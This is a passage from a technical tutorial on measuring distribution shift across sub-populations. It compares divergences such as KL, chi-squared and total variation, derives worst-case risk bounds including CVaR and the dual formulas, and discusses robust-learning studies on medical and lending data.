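Changing the value of chi-squared's generator at w = 0 from 1 to 5 violates this requirement. The generator is still convex, because a convex function may jump up at the end of its range, so the results about merging and splitting still hold. But a group whose weight shrinks towards zero contributes about p_k, while one that vanishes contributes 5p_k. If the worst case is for the safest group to vanish, a limit on shift size may let that group become arbitrarily small but not vanish. The risk then approaches a highest value without reaching it. No user would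 notice the difference, and the requirement mainly keeps the mathematics clean. All the divergences discussed here meet it, including the cap as long as it permits weights of exactly 1/α.

Şen and colleagues require just that the discrepancy be quasi-convex, lower semicontinuous, and zero only when the two distributions are equal. Every ball is then convex and closed, and contains the training distribution.

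If φ(w)/w grows without limit, any shift that adds a new group has infinite size. This condition suits a measure used to define a set of shifts to prepare for. Total variation does not meet it, so a limit of 0.2 allows a fifth of the data to come from a group that nobody has seen. The only safe assumption about such a group is that its loss is the highest possible.

The condition is inconvenient for describing a shift that has already happened, because KL(q‖p) is infinite whether one case in a million comes from a new group or all of them do. A training sample can also miss a rare group by chance, and KL(q‖p) computed from that sample is then infinite however small the true shift is.

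### Symmetry and the triangle inequality

Everyday distances are the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. KL and chi-squared have neither property, so people call them divergences rather than distances. Şen and colleagues don't require either property, and most work on robust learning does without them.

We have little reason to want a symmetric measure, because p and q play different roles. The training mix is fixed, and we want to measure how far the data in use may differ from it. A symmetric measure would also have to assign the same size to adding a group as to removing it.

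The triangle inequality would be more useful. If the mix drifts from p to r one year and from r to q the next, the inequality guarantees that the size of the whole shift is at most the sum of the sizes of the two steps. KL does not satisfy it. For example, if the share of the rare groups rises from 10% to 30% and then to 50%, the two steps have sizes 0.154 and 0.087, which add up to 0.24, but the whole shift has size 0.511. Smooth divergences grow roughly with the square of the change, so splitting a shift into small steps shrinks the total. A team that checked only each year's change could miss a large drift.

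There is a partial substitute. Gour and Tomamichel (2020), in *Entropy and relative entropy from information-theoretic principles*, prove for a class of measures that includes KL(q‖p) that

D(q‖p) ≤ D(q‖r) + log(largest r_k/p_k).

The bound adds the size of one step to the logarithm of the other step's largest weight. We can prove this for KL(q‖p), with r as the intermediate distribution, by writing log(q_k/p_k) as log(q_k/r_k) + log(r_k/p_k), averaging over q, and replacing the second term by its maximum. In the example the bound is 0.087 + log 3, or 1.19, which is valid but more than twice the true value. If chaining shifts matters, total variation is the simpler choice because it satisfies the triangle inequality, as does the square root of squared Hellinger.

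### Independent attributes

Suppose that groups are combinations of two attributes, such as whether a patient is over 80 and whether the hospital used a portable X-ray machine, and that the attributes are independent both in training and in use. A measure is additive if the size of the combined shift is then the sum of the sizes of the shifts in each attribute. Mu and colleagues describe this as a principle of non-interaction, meaning that considering two unrelated changes together should not make them larger or smaller.

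In this table each attribute rises from 10% to 50% of the data.

| Measure | One attribute | Both attributes |
|---|---|---|
| KL(q‖p) | 0.511 | 1.02 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.02 | 2.04 |
| Pearson chi-squared | 1.78 | 6.72 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.106 | 0.20 |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The weight of a combined group is the product of the two attributes' weights. KL and Rényi divergence are additive because they take logarithms, which turn products into sums. For chi-squared, 1 + chi-squared of the combined shift is the product of the values of 1 + chi-squared for the two attributes (2.78 × 2.78 = 7.72). The same rule holds for 1 minus squared Hellinger (0.894 × 0.894 = 0.80). Both rules follow from formulas that van Erven and Harremoës give for chi-squared in terms of the Rényi divergence of order 2 and for squared Hellinger in terms of the Rényi divergence of order ½.

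Total variation has no such rule, because the values for separate attributes do not determine the value for their combination. An attribute that rises from 30% to 70% also has a total variation of 0.40, but two such independent attributes together have a total variation of 0.40, not 0.56.

Additivity is essential in information theory, where people study the divergence per observation over long runs of independent observations. For planning against shifts it is a convenience, because one can set a budget for each attribute and add the budgets up if the attributes are independent. If one only needs a set of permitted mixes, chi-squared works just as well, since every chi-squared ball is also a ball of the additive order-2 divergence.

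### Which measures satisfy the requirements?

A measure is decomposable if it is a sum over groups of the same function δ(p_k, q_k), so we can say how much each group contributes. For three or more groups, any decomposable measure that obeys the data processing inequality is an f-divergence. Jiao and colleagues credit this theorem to Pardo and Vajda and note that it still holds if the data processing inequality is replaced by the weaker splitting property.

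The proof starts from the requirement that splitting a group into parts with the same weight w_k = q_k/p_k leaves the total unchanged, so δ(p_k, q_k) = δ(ap_k, aq_k) + δ((1 − a)p_k, (1 − a)q_k) for every fraction a. Unless δ is wildly irregular, this means that scaling both shares by some factor scales the contribution by the same factor, which gives δ(p_k, q_k) = p_k δ(1, q_k/p_k). Writing the second factor as φ(w_k) yields the f-divergence formula. The merging property then implies that φ is convex.

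The theorem is false when there are only two groups, which went unnoticed until Jiao and colleagues found the gap in the proof. With two groups, there is no spare group to split into, so the only relabelling that loses no information is swapping the two names. Their counterexample is 4(q_1 − p_1)², the square of twice the total variation. No relabelling can raise it, because none can raise total variation and squaring preserves order. It is also decomposable, as the sum of 2(q_k − p_k)² over the two groups, but it is not an f-divergence. It equals twice the squared Euclidean distance, so Euclidean distance passes the merging test for two groups and fails it only when there are more.

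Decomposability rules out many measures that obey the data processing inequality. If we apply an increasing function that maps zero to zero to any f-divergence, the result still obeys the inequality but is generally not decomposable. Rényi divergence is one example. If we drop decomposability, we need another requirement to limit the choice of measures, usually additivity.

Gour and Tomamichel take this route. They define a relative entropy as a measure that is additive, obeys the data processing inequality and equals log 2 when a group with half of the training data takes over completely. From these properties alone they derive that a complete takeover by any group has size log(1/p_k), which is 3.0 for each rare group in the example. They also show that every relative entropy lies between the Rényi divergences of order 0 and of infinite order. The order-0 divergence is log(1/s), where s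 is the combined training share of the groups that remain in use, so it is zero as long as no group vanishes. For the shift in the example, these bounds are 0 and 1.61, so the three properties only loosely constrain its size.

Gour and Tomamichel also show that if a relative entropy is zero for one pair of different mixes, it is zero for every pair of mixes that contain the same groups. Additivity makes it zero for any number of independent draws from the two mixes as well. With enough draws, one can tell the mixes apart almost perfectly, so by data processing the measure must also be zero for distributions that barely overlap. The order-0 divergence behaves like this. It also jumps up when a group's share reaches zero, and they prove that requiring lower semicontinuity is enough to rule out such measures.

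They left open whether every relative entropy is a weighted average of Rényi divergences. Mu and colleagues prove a theorem of that form for measures defined on continuous as well as finite distributions. Their theorem applies to measures that are additive, satisfy the data processing inequality and are finite whenever the weights are bounded above and away from zero. For all shifts with such weights, each of these measures is a weighted combination of Rényi divergences of order ½ and above, taken in both directions. The proof compares two pairs of distributions. If one pair has the higher Rényi divergence at every order and in both directions, then, apart from borderline cases, some random processing turns many independent draws from that pair into equally many draws from the other. Data processing and additivity then imply that the measure ranks the two pairs the same way the Rényi divergences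 do.

KL(p‖q) is additive and obeys the data processing inequality, but it is not a relative entropy in Gour and Tomamichel's sense, because it is infinite when one sub-population takes over completely. Mu and colleagues' theorem does cover it.

### Bregman divergences

Machine learning has another large family of divergences, which also starts from a convex function. Let G be a strictly convex function of the whole list of shares. The Bregman divergence of q from p is the height of G at q above the tangent to G at p:

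B(q, p) = G(q) − G(p) − (slope of G at p) · (q − p).

The divergence is the squared Euclidean distance if G is the sum of the squared shares, and KL(q‖p) if G is the sum of q_k log q_k. Any such divergence is convex in q and is zero only when q = p.

Its special attraction is how it handles averages. Suppose several hospitals have different mixes of patients, and we want the single training mix from which they diverge least on average. We would expect this to be the average of their mixes. Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte cite a theorem by Banerjee, Guo and Wang that, among sufficiently smooth measures, only Bregman divergences always give this answer. With chi-squared, if a group makes up 10% of patients at one hospital and 50% at another, the best training mix has the group at 33% instead of 30%.

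But apart from KL, Bregman divergences fail the tests that matter most here. Jiao and colleagues prove that with three or more groups, only multiples of KL pass the equal-weight splitting test among Bregman divergences, even without assuming decomposability. With two groups, where splitting is impossible, any G that treats the groups alike passes. They also prove that for two or more groups, only multiples of KL are both Bregman divergences and f-divergences. KL is therefore the only choice that offers both the averaging property and stability under merging. This is a weak reason to prefer KL for measuring shift, because the training mix is usually given rather than chosen as a representative.

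### Measures and properties

In this table "Rényi" means order 2, and the cap permits weights of exactly 1/α. The row on mergers assumes at least three groups.

| Property | Total variation | Pearson chi-squared | KL(q‖p) | KL(p‖q) | Squared Hellinger | Cap | Rényi | Squared Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero only when q = p | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Convex in q | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
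| Convex balls | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ignores group names | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Never rises in a merger | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Unchanged by equal-weight splits | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sum of one term per group | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Additive | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
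| Lower semicontinuous | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Infinite for a new group | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Symmetric | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Triangle inequality | yes | no | no | no | square root only | no | no | square root only |

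## How much can a shift of a given size harm a fixed model?

Two shifts of the same size can change a model's risk by very different amounts, and one may raise it while the other lowers it. Kim and colleagues prove an identity that separates the causes. For a fixed model,

change in risk = total variation × range of group risks × A.

The range is the highest group risk minus the lowest, and A, the alignment factor, is a number between −1 and 1.

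The proof uses the fact that total variation is the share of the data that moves between groups. The change in risk is the total variation times the difference between two averages. The first is the average risk of the groups that grow, weighted by how much each gains, and the second, which is subtracted from it, is the average risk of the groups that shrink, weighted by how much each loses. Both averages lie between the lowest and highest group risk, so their difference can't exceed the range in size. A is this difference divided by the range.

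In the cow and camel example, 40% of the data move. The two rare groups gain equally, and their risks of 0.30 and 0.40 average 0.35. The two common groups lose equally, and their risks average 0.075. The difference between these averages is 0.275 and the range of risks across all four groups is 0.35, so A is 0.275 / 0.35 = 0.786. The overall risk therefore rises by 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.786 = 0.11, from 0.1025 to 0.2125.

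Other shifts with the same total variation have quite different effects on the same model:

| Shift with total variation 0.40 | A | Change in risk | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points from cows on grass to camels on grass | 1 | +0.14 | 0.2425 |
| The actual shift | 0.79 | +0.11 | 0.2125 |
| 40 points from cows on grass to camels on sand | 0.14 | +0.02 | 0.1225 |
| 40 points to cows on grass, taken from the riskiest groups first | −0.32 | −0.045 | 0.0575 |

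The last shift is the most helpful one of its size. It can't reach A = −1 because the riskiest group's weight can fall by only five points.

Switching to another divergence would not help, because a divergence depends only on p and q, while the harm also depends on the group risks and on which groups grow. Data with two groups comes closest to an exception. A is then always 1 or −1, so total variation and the gap in risk determine the size of the change in risk, but not its sign.

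So a limit on a shift's size can only bound the harm from the worst shift within that limit. For total variation, the identity implies that the risk rises by at most δ times the range.

### The variance bound

For Pearson chi-squared there is a similar bound that uses all the group risks instead of only the two extremes. Write R(p) for the risk under the training mix. The change in risk is

R(q) − R(p) = sum of p_k (w_k − 1)(R_k − R(p)).

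We may subtract R(p) from each R_k without changing the sum, because the terms p_k (w_k − 1) add up to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Here the root-mean-square of w_k − 1 is the square root of chi-squared, and that of R_k − R(p) is the standard deviation σ of the group risks over the training data. So if chi-squared is at most δ,

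R(q) ≤ R(p) + √δ × σ.

In the example, σ is 0.0873 and chi-squared is 1.78, with a square root of 1.33. A shift of that size can raise the risk by at most 0.116, to 0.219. The actual shift raised it by 0.11, which is 95% of the maximum. This percentage is also the correlation between the weights and the group risks, which has the same role here as A has for total variation.

The square root makes small shifts expensive. Cutting δ to a quarter only halves the possible rise in risk.

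The bound is exact when the weights rise in a straight line with risk:

w_k = 1 + √δ × (R_k − R(p))/σ.

Hu and colleagues use these weights in training. They use the bound to evaluate classifiers and interpret σ as a classifier's sensitivity to changes in the mix. They note that the formula holds only if δ is not too large. When δ is too large, the straight line gives the safest groups negative weights, which no real mix can have. In the example, the weight on cows on grass reaches zero at δ = 2.76 and is negative for any larger δ.

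Beyond that point the formula overstates the worst case, at first only slightly. Duchi and Namkoong give a version that is right for every δ. In the notation used here, the worst-case risk is the smallest value, over all thresholds η, of

η + √(1 + δ) × √(sum of p_k max(R_k − η, 0)²).

At δ = 4 this gives 0.276, and the simpler formula gives 0.277. δ = 19 is the smallest shift that lets camels on grass make up all of the data. There the simpler formula gives 0.48, which is impossible because no group has a risk above 0.40.

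Kuhn and colleagues prove a converse for distributions in general. The square root of a shift's chi-squared is the furthest that the shift can move the average of any quantity that varies between groups, measured in that quantity's standard deviations in training. So the actual shift in the example can't raise any model's risk by more than 1.33 standard deviations of that model's group risks, and for some list of group risks it would raise the risk by exactly that much.

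### The general dual

Other divergences need a more general method. The worst-case problem is to choose the K group weights that maximize the risk, subject to a limit on the shift's size. The dual problem has only two variables, however many groups there are.

Pick any λ ≥ 0 and any η. For every permitted list of weights,

R(q) ≤ sum of p_k w_k R_k + λ(δ − sum of p_k φ(w_k)) + η(1 − sum of p_k w_k).

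The first sum is R(q) itself. The λ term isn't negative, because the size of the shift is at most δ, and the η term is zero, because the weights average 1. Collecting the terms for each group turns the right side into

η + λδ + sum of p_k [w_k(R_k − η) − λφ(w_k)].

Each bracket now involves only one group's weight, so we can replace it by the largest value it could take. Define φ*(s), the convex conjugate of φ, as the largest value of sw − φ(w) over all w ≥ 0. Then, for λ above zero,

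worst-case risk ≤ η + λδ + sum of p_k λφ*((R_k − η)/λ).

Every choice of λ and η gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. Kuhn and colleagues show that the lowest of these bounds equals the worst-case risk if δ is above zero, φ is continuous at 1, and no new groups can appear. They credit earlier versions of the result to Ben-Tal and co-authors and to Shapiro.

At the best choice, λ is the price of size: a slightly larger δ raises the worst-case risk by λ per unit. The weights that maximise the brackets are the worst ones. If φ is smooth, each positive weight satisfies

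φ'(w_k) = (R_k − η)/λ.

The slope of a convex function never decreases, so a riskier group never gets a smaller weight than a safer one. The choice of φ determines how steeply the weight rises with risk. For chi-squared, the slope of φ is 2(w − 1), which gives the straight line found above.

### KL and exponential weights

For KL(q‖p), take the generator w log w − w + 1. Its slope is log w, so the worst weights are

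w_k = exp((R_k − η)/λ),

and the conjugate is φ*(s) = exp(s) − 1. The weights must average 1, which fixes η at λ log(sum of p_k exp(R_k/λ)). With that value the terms in φ* cancel, leaving

worst-case risk = smallest value over λ of λδ + λ log(sum of p_k exp(R_k/λ)).

A simple one-dimensional search can find the best λ. In the example, with δ = 0.511, the best λ is about 0.133 and the worst-case risk is 0.218. Because the weights are exponential in risk, each additional 0.092 of risk doubles a group's weight at this λ, so camels on grass get a weight of 6.5 and cows on sand only 3.1.

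If the losses followed a normal distribution, the worst case under KL would be the average loss plus √(2δ) standard deviations. Kuhn and colleagues derive this formula for linear losses. In the example it gives 0.191, which is too low because the group risks are far from normal: a tenth of the data has risks well above the rest. An adversary with exponential weights can shift enough weight to those groups to raise the average loss above the formula's value.

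### Caps and total variation

The capped-ratio generator is zero up to 1/α and infinite beyond. The largest value of sw is then s/α if s is positive, and zero otherwise, so φ*(s) = max(s, 0)/α. The generator never takes a finite value other than zero, so δ is irrelevant, and letting λ shrink to zero removes the λδ term. What remains is

worst-case risk = smallest value over η of η + (1/α) × sum of p_k max(R_k − η, 0).

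This is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average risk over the worst fraction α of the data. The adversary gives the riskiest group the largest permitted weight, then the next riskiest, and continues until the shares add up to 1. The best η is the risk of the last group to receive weight.

With a cap of 5, α is 0.2, so we need the worst fifth of the training data. The two rare groups supply 10% of the training data, and the other 10% comes from camels on sand. The average risk is (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.10)/0.2 = 0.225. This calculation assigns every case the average risk of its group. Reweighting single data points instead of groups would allow a higher average.

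The worst case under a total variation limit also has a simple solution. The adversary moves a share δ of the data to the riskiest group, taking from the safest group first. Kuhn and colleagues write the resulting loss as δ times the highest loss plus 1 − δ times the CVaR of the worst 1 − δ of the data. In the example, this gives 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.1375 = 0.2425.

If the adversary could also add a new group on which the model is always wrong, the worst case would double to 0.4825.

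### The worst mixes in the example

Each limit in this table is just large enough to allow the actual shift. The table also includes reverse KL, KL(p‖q), for comparison. The group columns give each group's share of the data.

| Limit | Cows on grass | Camels on sand | Cows on sand | Camels on grass | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% | 0.1025 |
| Actual shift | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.2125 |
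| KL(q‖p) at most 0.511 | 21% | 31% | 15% | 33% | 0.218 |
| Chi-squared at most 1.78 | 9% | 43% | 20% | 28% | 0.219 |
| KL(p‖q) at most 0.368 | 24% | 28% | 8% | 40% | 0.224 |
| No weight above 5 | 0% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.225 |
| Total variation at most 0.40 | 5% | 45% | 5% | 45% | 0.2425 |
| Any weights | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

The mixes differ more than the risks do. Chi-squared penalizes very large weights heavily, so its adversary divides the added share fairly evenly between the two rare groups. It takes nearly all of that share from cows on grass and very little from camels on sand, whose risk of 0.10 is close to the average. Total variation and reverse KL penalize very large weights less, and their adversaries concentrate the increase on camels on grass. Under total variation, the share of cows on sand doesn't grow, even though they are the second riskiest group. Under the cap,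 both rare groups reach the largest permitted weight, so it doesn't matter which is riskier.

All the limits except total variation give a worst case within about 0.013 of the actual risk. This is partly luck, because the actual shift happened to move weight to the risky groups, which left little room for a worse shift of the same size. If 40 points had instead moved from cows on grass to camels on sand, the risk would have risen by only 0.02. The smallest chi-squared limit that permits this shift is 0.71, and its worst case is 0.176, a rise of 0.074. The total variation limit would still be 0.40 and would still permit a rise of 0.14, seven times the rise this shift would cause.

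Errors in the group risks may matter more than the choice between these divergences. A small error in R_k changes the worst-case risk by that error times the group's share of the worst mix. In a held-out sample of 2,000 training cases, about 100 would be camels on grass, so the estimate of their risk, 0.40, would have a standard error of about 0.05. Under KL the group makes up a third of the worst mix, so it alone adds an error of about 0.016 to the worst-case risk. This is more than twice the gap between the worst-case risks under KL and under the cap. The adversary puts most weight on high-risk groups, which are often rare, and we know the risks of rare groups least well.

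### Charging for the shift instead of limiting it

A penalised search for the worst mix, which sets no limit on size, maximises

R(q) − λD(q‖p).

Here we choose λ in advance and let V(λ) be the maximum. The same steps as before show that V(λ) is the minimum over η of η + the sum over k of p_k λφ*((R_k − η)/λ), which is the dual without the λδ term. The worst-case risk within a limit δ is therefore the minimum of V(λ) + λδ over all λ. The mix that is worst for the limit is also worst for the penalty at the λ that attains this minimum.

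The penalised form gives a guarantee for shifts of every size at once. Since V(λ) is the maximum, every mix q satisfies

R(q) ≤ V(λ) + λD(q‖p).

A single λ gives a bound that is tight at one shift size and looser at others. For KL in the example, λ = 0.133 gives V = 0.151, so the model's risk is at most 0.151 + 0.133 × KL(q‖p) for any mix of sub-populations. At a KL of 0.511, the bound is 0.218, the same as the worst case found above. With no shift, the bound is 0.151, well above the true risk of 0.1025.

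For KL, V(λ) equals λ log(sum of p_k exp(R_k/λ)), which people in finance call the entropic risk measure. For chi-squared, as long as no weight would be negative, V(λ) is R(p) + σ²/(4λ), the average plus a multiple of the variance.

Both are examples of the optimised certainty equivalent, which Ben-Tal and Teboulle developed in work that began in 1986. They imagined somebody who faces an uncertain loss and can pay part of it now. The rest comes later and causes disutility, which grows faster than the loss. The certainty equivalent is the total cost under the best division between now and later. Kuhn and colleagues explain that, for smooth generators that grow fast enough, this cost equals the maximum of the expected loss minus the f-divergence if the disutility function is the conjugate φ*. So someone who is sure of the mix but dislikes uneven risks can rank models in exactly the same way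 as someone who cares only about the average but fears a shift.

### Convex risk measures and variational preferences

As Kuhn and colleagues define it, a convex risk measure has three properties. Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the measure, raising some losses never lowers it, and the measure of a blend of two loss functions is at most the same blend of their measures. V(λ) has these properties for every f-divergence because it is defined as a maximum over mixes, the risk of each mix has the same properties, and the penalty doesn't depend on the losses.

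The simple variance formula loses the second property when δ is too large. At δ = 4, reducing the model's risk on cows on grass from 0.05 to 0 would increase the formula's value from 0.277 to 0.286, so an improvement on one group would make the model look worse. The true worst-case risk stays at 0.276 because the worst mix contains no cows on grass.

A coherent risk measure must also double when all losses double. The worst-case risk within a fixed limit does, because doubling the losses leaves the set of permitted mixes unchanged. The penalised form generally doesn't. In the example, doubling the losses raises V from 0.151 to 0.444 at the same λ, because the adversary gains more from a given shift while the penalty for it stays the same. A suitable λ therefore depends on the units of the loss, while δ has the same meaning in any units.

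Economists reached the same two forms by studying choice under unknown probabilities. In the Ellsberg paradox, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one whose proportions they don't know. The second urn is a mixture with unknown weights. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theory explains this preference by supposing that people judge each option by its worst expected outcome over a set of distributions, which corresponds to a limit on the shift. Hansen and Sargent, who study economic policy when the model of the economy may be wrong, also use a penalty based on KL.

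Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini combined the two rules in their 2006 theory of variational preferences. In terms of losses, a person with these preferences judges an option by the maximum, over distributions q, of its expected loss under q minus a penalty c(q). If the penalty is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, this gives Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. If the penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence, it gives Hansen and Sargent's.

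The two theories differ in an axiom about stakes. Suppose we replace each of two options with a lottery that gives that option with some probability and otherwise a fixed outcome, with the probability and the outcome the same for both. Gilboa and Schmeidler require that this never changes which option a person prefers. Maccheroni and his co-authors let the preference depend on the probability, but not on the fixed outcome. Lowering the probability shrinks the stakes, so their weaker axiom allows the dependence on scale that separates convex from coherent risk measures.

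Their axioms require c to be convex and lower semicontinuous, with a minimum of zero, but do not require it to be an f-divergence. Choosing an f-divergence therefore needs another justification, such as stability under merging or splitting the groups.

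## What can be said when the sub-populations are not known in advance?

A developer may have no list of groups to reweight. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, give the example of lenders in the United States, who are not allowed to ask applicants about race except to demonstrate compliance with anti-discrimination rules. Even with full records, the worst-off group may be a combination that nobody thought to check. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, found that the errors of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone. One response is to give every data point its own weight and look at every sub-population above a certain size, named or not.

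### All sub-populations above a given size

Let P be the distribution of the training data. A distribution Q is a sub-population with a share of at least α if

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ for some a ≥ α,

where Q′ is whatever remains. Q could be patients over 80, or blurry photographs taken on Tuesdays, or a collection of cases with no simple description.

Since (1 − a)Q′ is never negative, aQ can't exceed P anywhere. The density ratio w = Q/P is therefore at most 1/a, and so at most 1/α. Conversely, if w never exceeds 1/α, then P − αQ is never negative, and dividing it by 1 − α gives a valid Q′. So Q is a sub-population with a share of at least α exactly when its weights never exceed 1/α. This cap now applies to single cases instead of groups.

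This also limits their chi-squared divergence, which is the average of w² minus 1. Because w is at most 1/α, w² is at most w/α. The weights average 1, so

chi-squared ≤ 1/α − 1.

For a fifth of the data, the chi-squared limit is 4. A sub-population reaches this limit if it contains all the cases of some kind and that kind makes up exactly a fifth of the data. But the limit also allows a rare kind of case to rise from 1% to about 21%, which the cap of 5 forbids. Preparing for the whole chi-squared ball therefore covers every sub-population of that size and many other shifts.

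The worst-case risk over these sub-populations is the CVaR of the individual losses, with the same dual formula as for groups. It can be much higher than the worst-case risk over groups. In the cow and camel example, a cap of 5 on the group weights gave a worst-case risk of 0.225. If the risks are error rates, the model is wrong on 10.25% of the training cases. The worst fifth of the data contains all of these errors, so the worst-case error rate is 0.1025/0.2, or about 51%. At α = 0.1 it is 100%, because the worst tenth of the data consists entirely of errors.

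For error rates, this worst case is the average error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. Two models with the same average therefore have the same worst case, even if one treats its groups more evenly. Hu and colleagues base their objection to separate weights in classification on this problem. Graded losses, such as the squared error of a predicted dose, do not have this particular problem.

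### Uniform performance and its cost in data

Duchi and Namkoong train models by weighting individual cases. They look for the model with the lowest worst-case risk over all distributions within a given f-divergence of the training distribution. The model's risk on any sub-population within that limit is at most this worst case, even if nobody has identified the sub-population. They call this uniform performance.

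In a simple example, the data come from several populations, and each observation is its population's mean plus noise. The task is to choose one point with a low squared distance to the observations. Ordinary training gives the average of the means, weighted by the populations' shares. Minimising CVaR moves the point as α shrinks, and in the limit gives the point that minimises the distance to the furthest mean. Someone who knew the populations and wanted to protect the worst-off one would choose the same point.

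Duchi and Namkoong also used a training set of 60,000 digits, mostly handwritten but some typewritten, without labelling which were which. They limited chi-squared to 100 (50 in their convention), enough to cover every sub-population with a share of about 1%. With 1% typewritten digits in training, the robust method reduced the error rate on typewritten test digits from 6.0% to 5.2%. With 10%, it reduced the rate from 2.1% to 0.6%. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.2 percentage points.

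Their theorems concern how much data such protection requires. For the Cressie–Read divergence with parameter β above 1, let β* = β/(β − 1). If losses are bounded and the class of models is not too complex, the trained model's worst-case risk exceeds the lowest achievable one by an amount that shrinks roughly like

n^(−1/max(β*, 2)),

where n is the number of training cases. For β = 2 or more, this is the usual rate in statistics, and halving the error takes four times as much data. At β = 1.5 it takes eight times as much, and at β = 1.25 it takes 32 times as much. Duchi and Namkoong prove that no other method can guarantee a faster rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

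Rare, large losses cause the slowdown. Suppose the loss is M with a small probability p and 0 otherwise. Raising that probability to q requires a divergence of roughly p(q/p)^β, ignoring constants. Under a fixed divergence limit, the adversary can therefore raise the probability to roughly p^(1/β*). If p is 1/n, more than a third of samples of size n contain no such loss, yet the loss adds about M × n^(−1/β*) to the true worst-case risk. With 1,000 cases and β = 1.5, that is about a tenth of M. A generator that grows slowly for large weights protects against large increases in rare cases, about which a sample provides the least information.

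The proof for trained models approximates the whole class of models by a finite list. This fails for some simple classes, such as classifiers that output "yes" on an interval and "no" elsewhere, because any two different intervals give opposite outputs on some input. *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) uses a different measure of complexity that can handle such cases. Its rate is slower, n^(−1/(2β*)), so at β = 2 halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. The paper does not show that the slower rate is unavoidable.

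### Averaging out the noise

The cases with the highest losses are often just the noisiest. Duchi and colleagues illustrate this with a regression problem in which the input x lies between −1 and 1. For the 15% of cases with a negative x, the answer y is exactly the absolute value of x. For the other 85%, y is x plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The model must predict y as a slope times x, and the loss is the absolute error. Ordinary training produces a slope of 1, which gives an average loss of 1 for the cases with a negative x and 0.80 for the rest.

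Under this model, the worst 15% of individual cases have an average loss of 1.89. But about three quarters of them come from the right, where the slope is correct and the loss is all noise. Training against this worst case would therefore mostly target noise rather than the minority on the left, whose loss a different slope could reduce.

Duchi and colleagues therefore average the loss over y for each x before looking for the worst cases. This gives the conditional risk, the expected loss given x. In the example, it is 0.80 everywhere on the right and 2|x| on the left. Most of the worst 15% now come from the left, and the average over that 15% is 1.16, much nearer to the minority's true loss of 1. The worst-case risk is now the CVaR of the conditional risk, which can't exceed the CVaR of the individual losses because averaging only brings the extremes closer together.

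This approach assumes covariate shift, meaning that the relation of y to x stays the same, which can be too optimistic. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting whether offenders will reoffend from the type of crime. Income and location also affect reoffending and may differ between racial groups, so if a model leaves them out, the relation between crime type and reoffending may differ between groups. They extend the method with an upper bound on the worst-case risk that depends on how strongly such unmeasured variables affect the loss.

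One can also reweight by only some of the variables, Z, such as a photograph's location, and average the loss over the rest. If Z is a group label, this gives the worst case over capped group weights. If Z is the whole pair (x, y), nothing is left to average over, and the result is the worst case over capped weights on single cases. Other choices of Z fall between these extremes.

The conditional risk is hard to estimate because the data contain only one loss per case, not the expected loss. If several annotators can label each input, their labels can be averaged. Duchi and colleagues prove that the error then shrinks at the usual rate in both the number of inputs and the number of labels per input. But repeated labels are sometimes impossible to get, since a patient, for example, has only one outcome. Without them, Duchi and colleagues assume that the conditional risk varies smoothly with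 x, and the guaranteed rate is then at best n^(−1/(d + 1)) for d input variables. At that rate, halving the error with nine variables would take about 1,000 times as much data. Their method did better in experiments, and they suspect that the guarantee is too pessimistic.

Li and colleagues address the easier task of evaluating a finished model. On part of the data, they train a second model to predict the first one's loss from Z. On the rest, they average the predicted losses over the fraction α of cases with the highest predictions, then add the average amount by which the actual losses of those cases exceed the predictions. The result is close to the actual average loss of those cases. They show that with this correction, the estimate's error shrinks at the usual n^(−1/2) rate even if the second model's error shrinks more slowly, at about n^(−1/3).

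The error bounds grow in proportion to 1/α, so they are looser for small sub-populations. The estimate also tends to make the model under test look safer than it is, because when the second model picks out the wrong cases, their true average loss is lower than that of the worst cases.

### Holding some variables fixed

Reweighting by all the inputs can mix the shift of interest with other changes. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, wanted to know how a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, would perform if doctors ordered laboratory tests differently. When they reweighted by all the inputs, the worst sub-population had a very different age distribution from the original patients, so it reflected a change in who came to the hospital as well as in what doctors did.

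They therefore kept the joint distribution of demographics and disease status fixed and changed only the probability that a patient is tested, given those variables. The other variables still depend on these in the same way. This amounts to taking the worst fraction α separately within each group of patients with the same demographics and disease status, so each group keeps its share of the population.

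The evaluation used 10,000 patients from a hospital where doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients. A second hospital had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them. As α fell, the worst sub-populations contained a larger share of tested patients, reaching 23% at α = 0.39. The estimated accuracy at that α was roughly the model's actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but the worst-case estimate is only a lower bound on accuracy, and another hospital with the same rate could have ordered its tests in a pattern that made the model more accurate.

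Li and colleagues argue that this method's estimator needs a further correction for errors in the estimated threshold that separates the worst cases from the rest, and that the published proof is wrong. Their objection to the estimator seems mistaken. The true threshold minimises the formula for the worst-case risk, so a small error in estimating it has no first-order effect. The existing correction for the predicted losses removes the first-order effect of errors in those predictions.

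### The smallest acceptable sub-population

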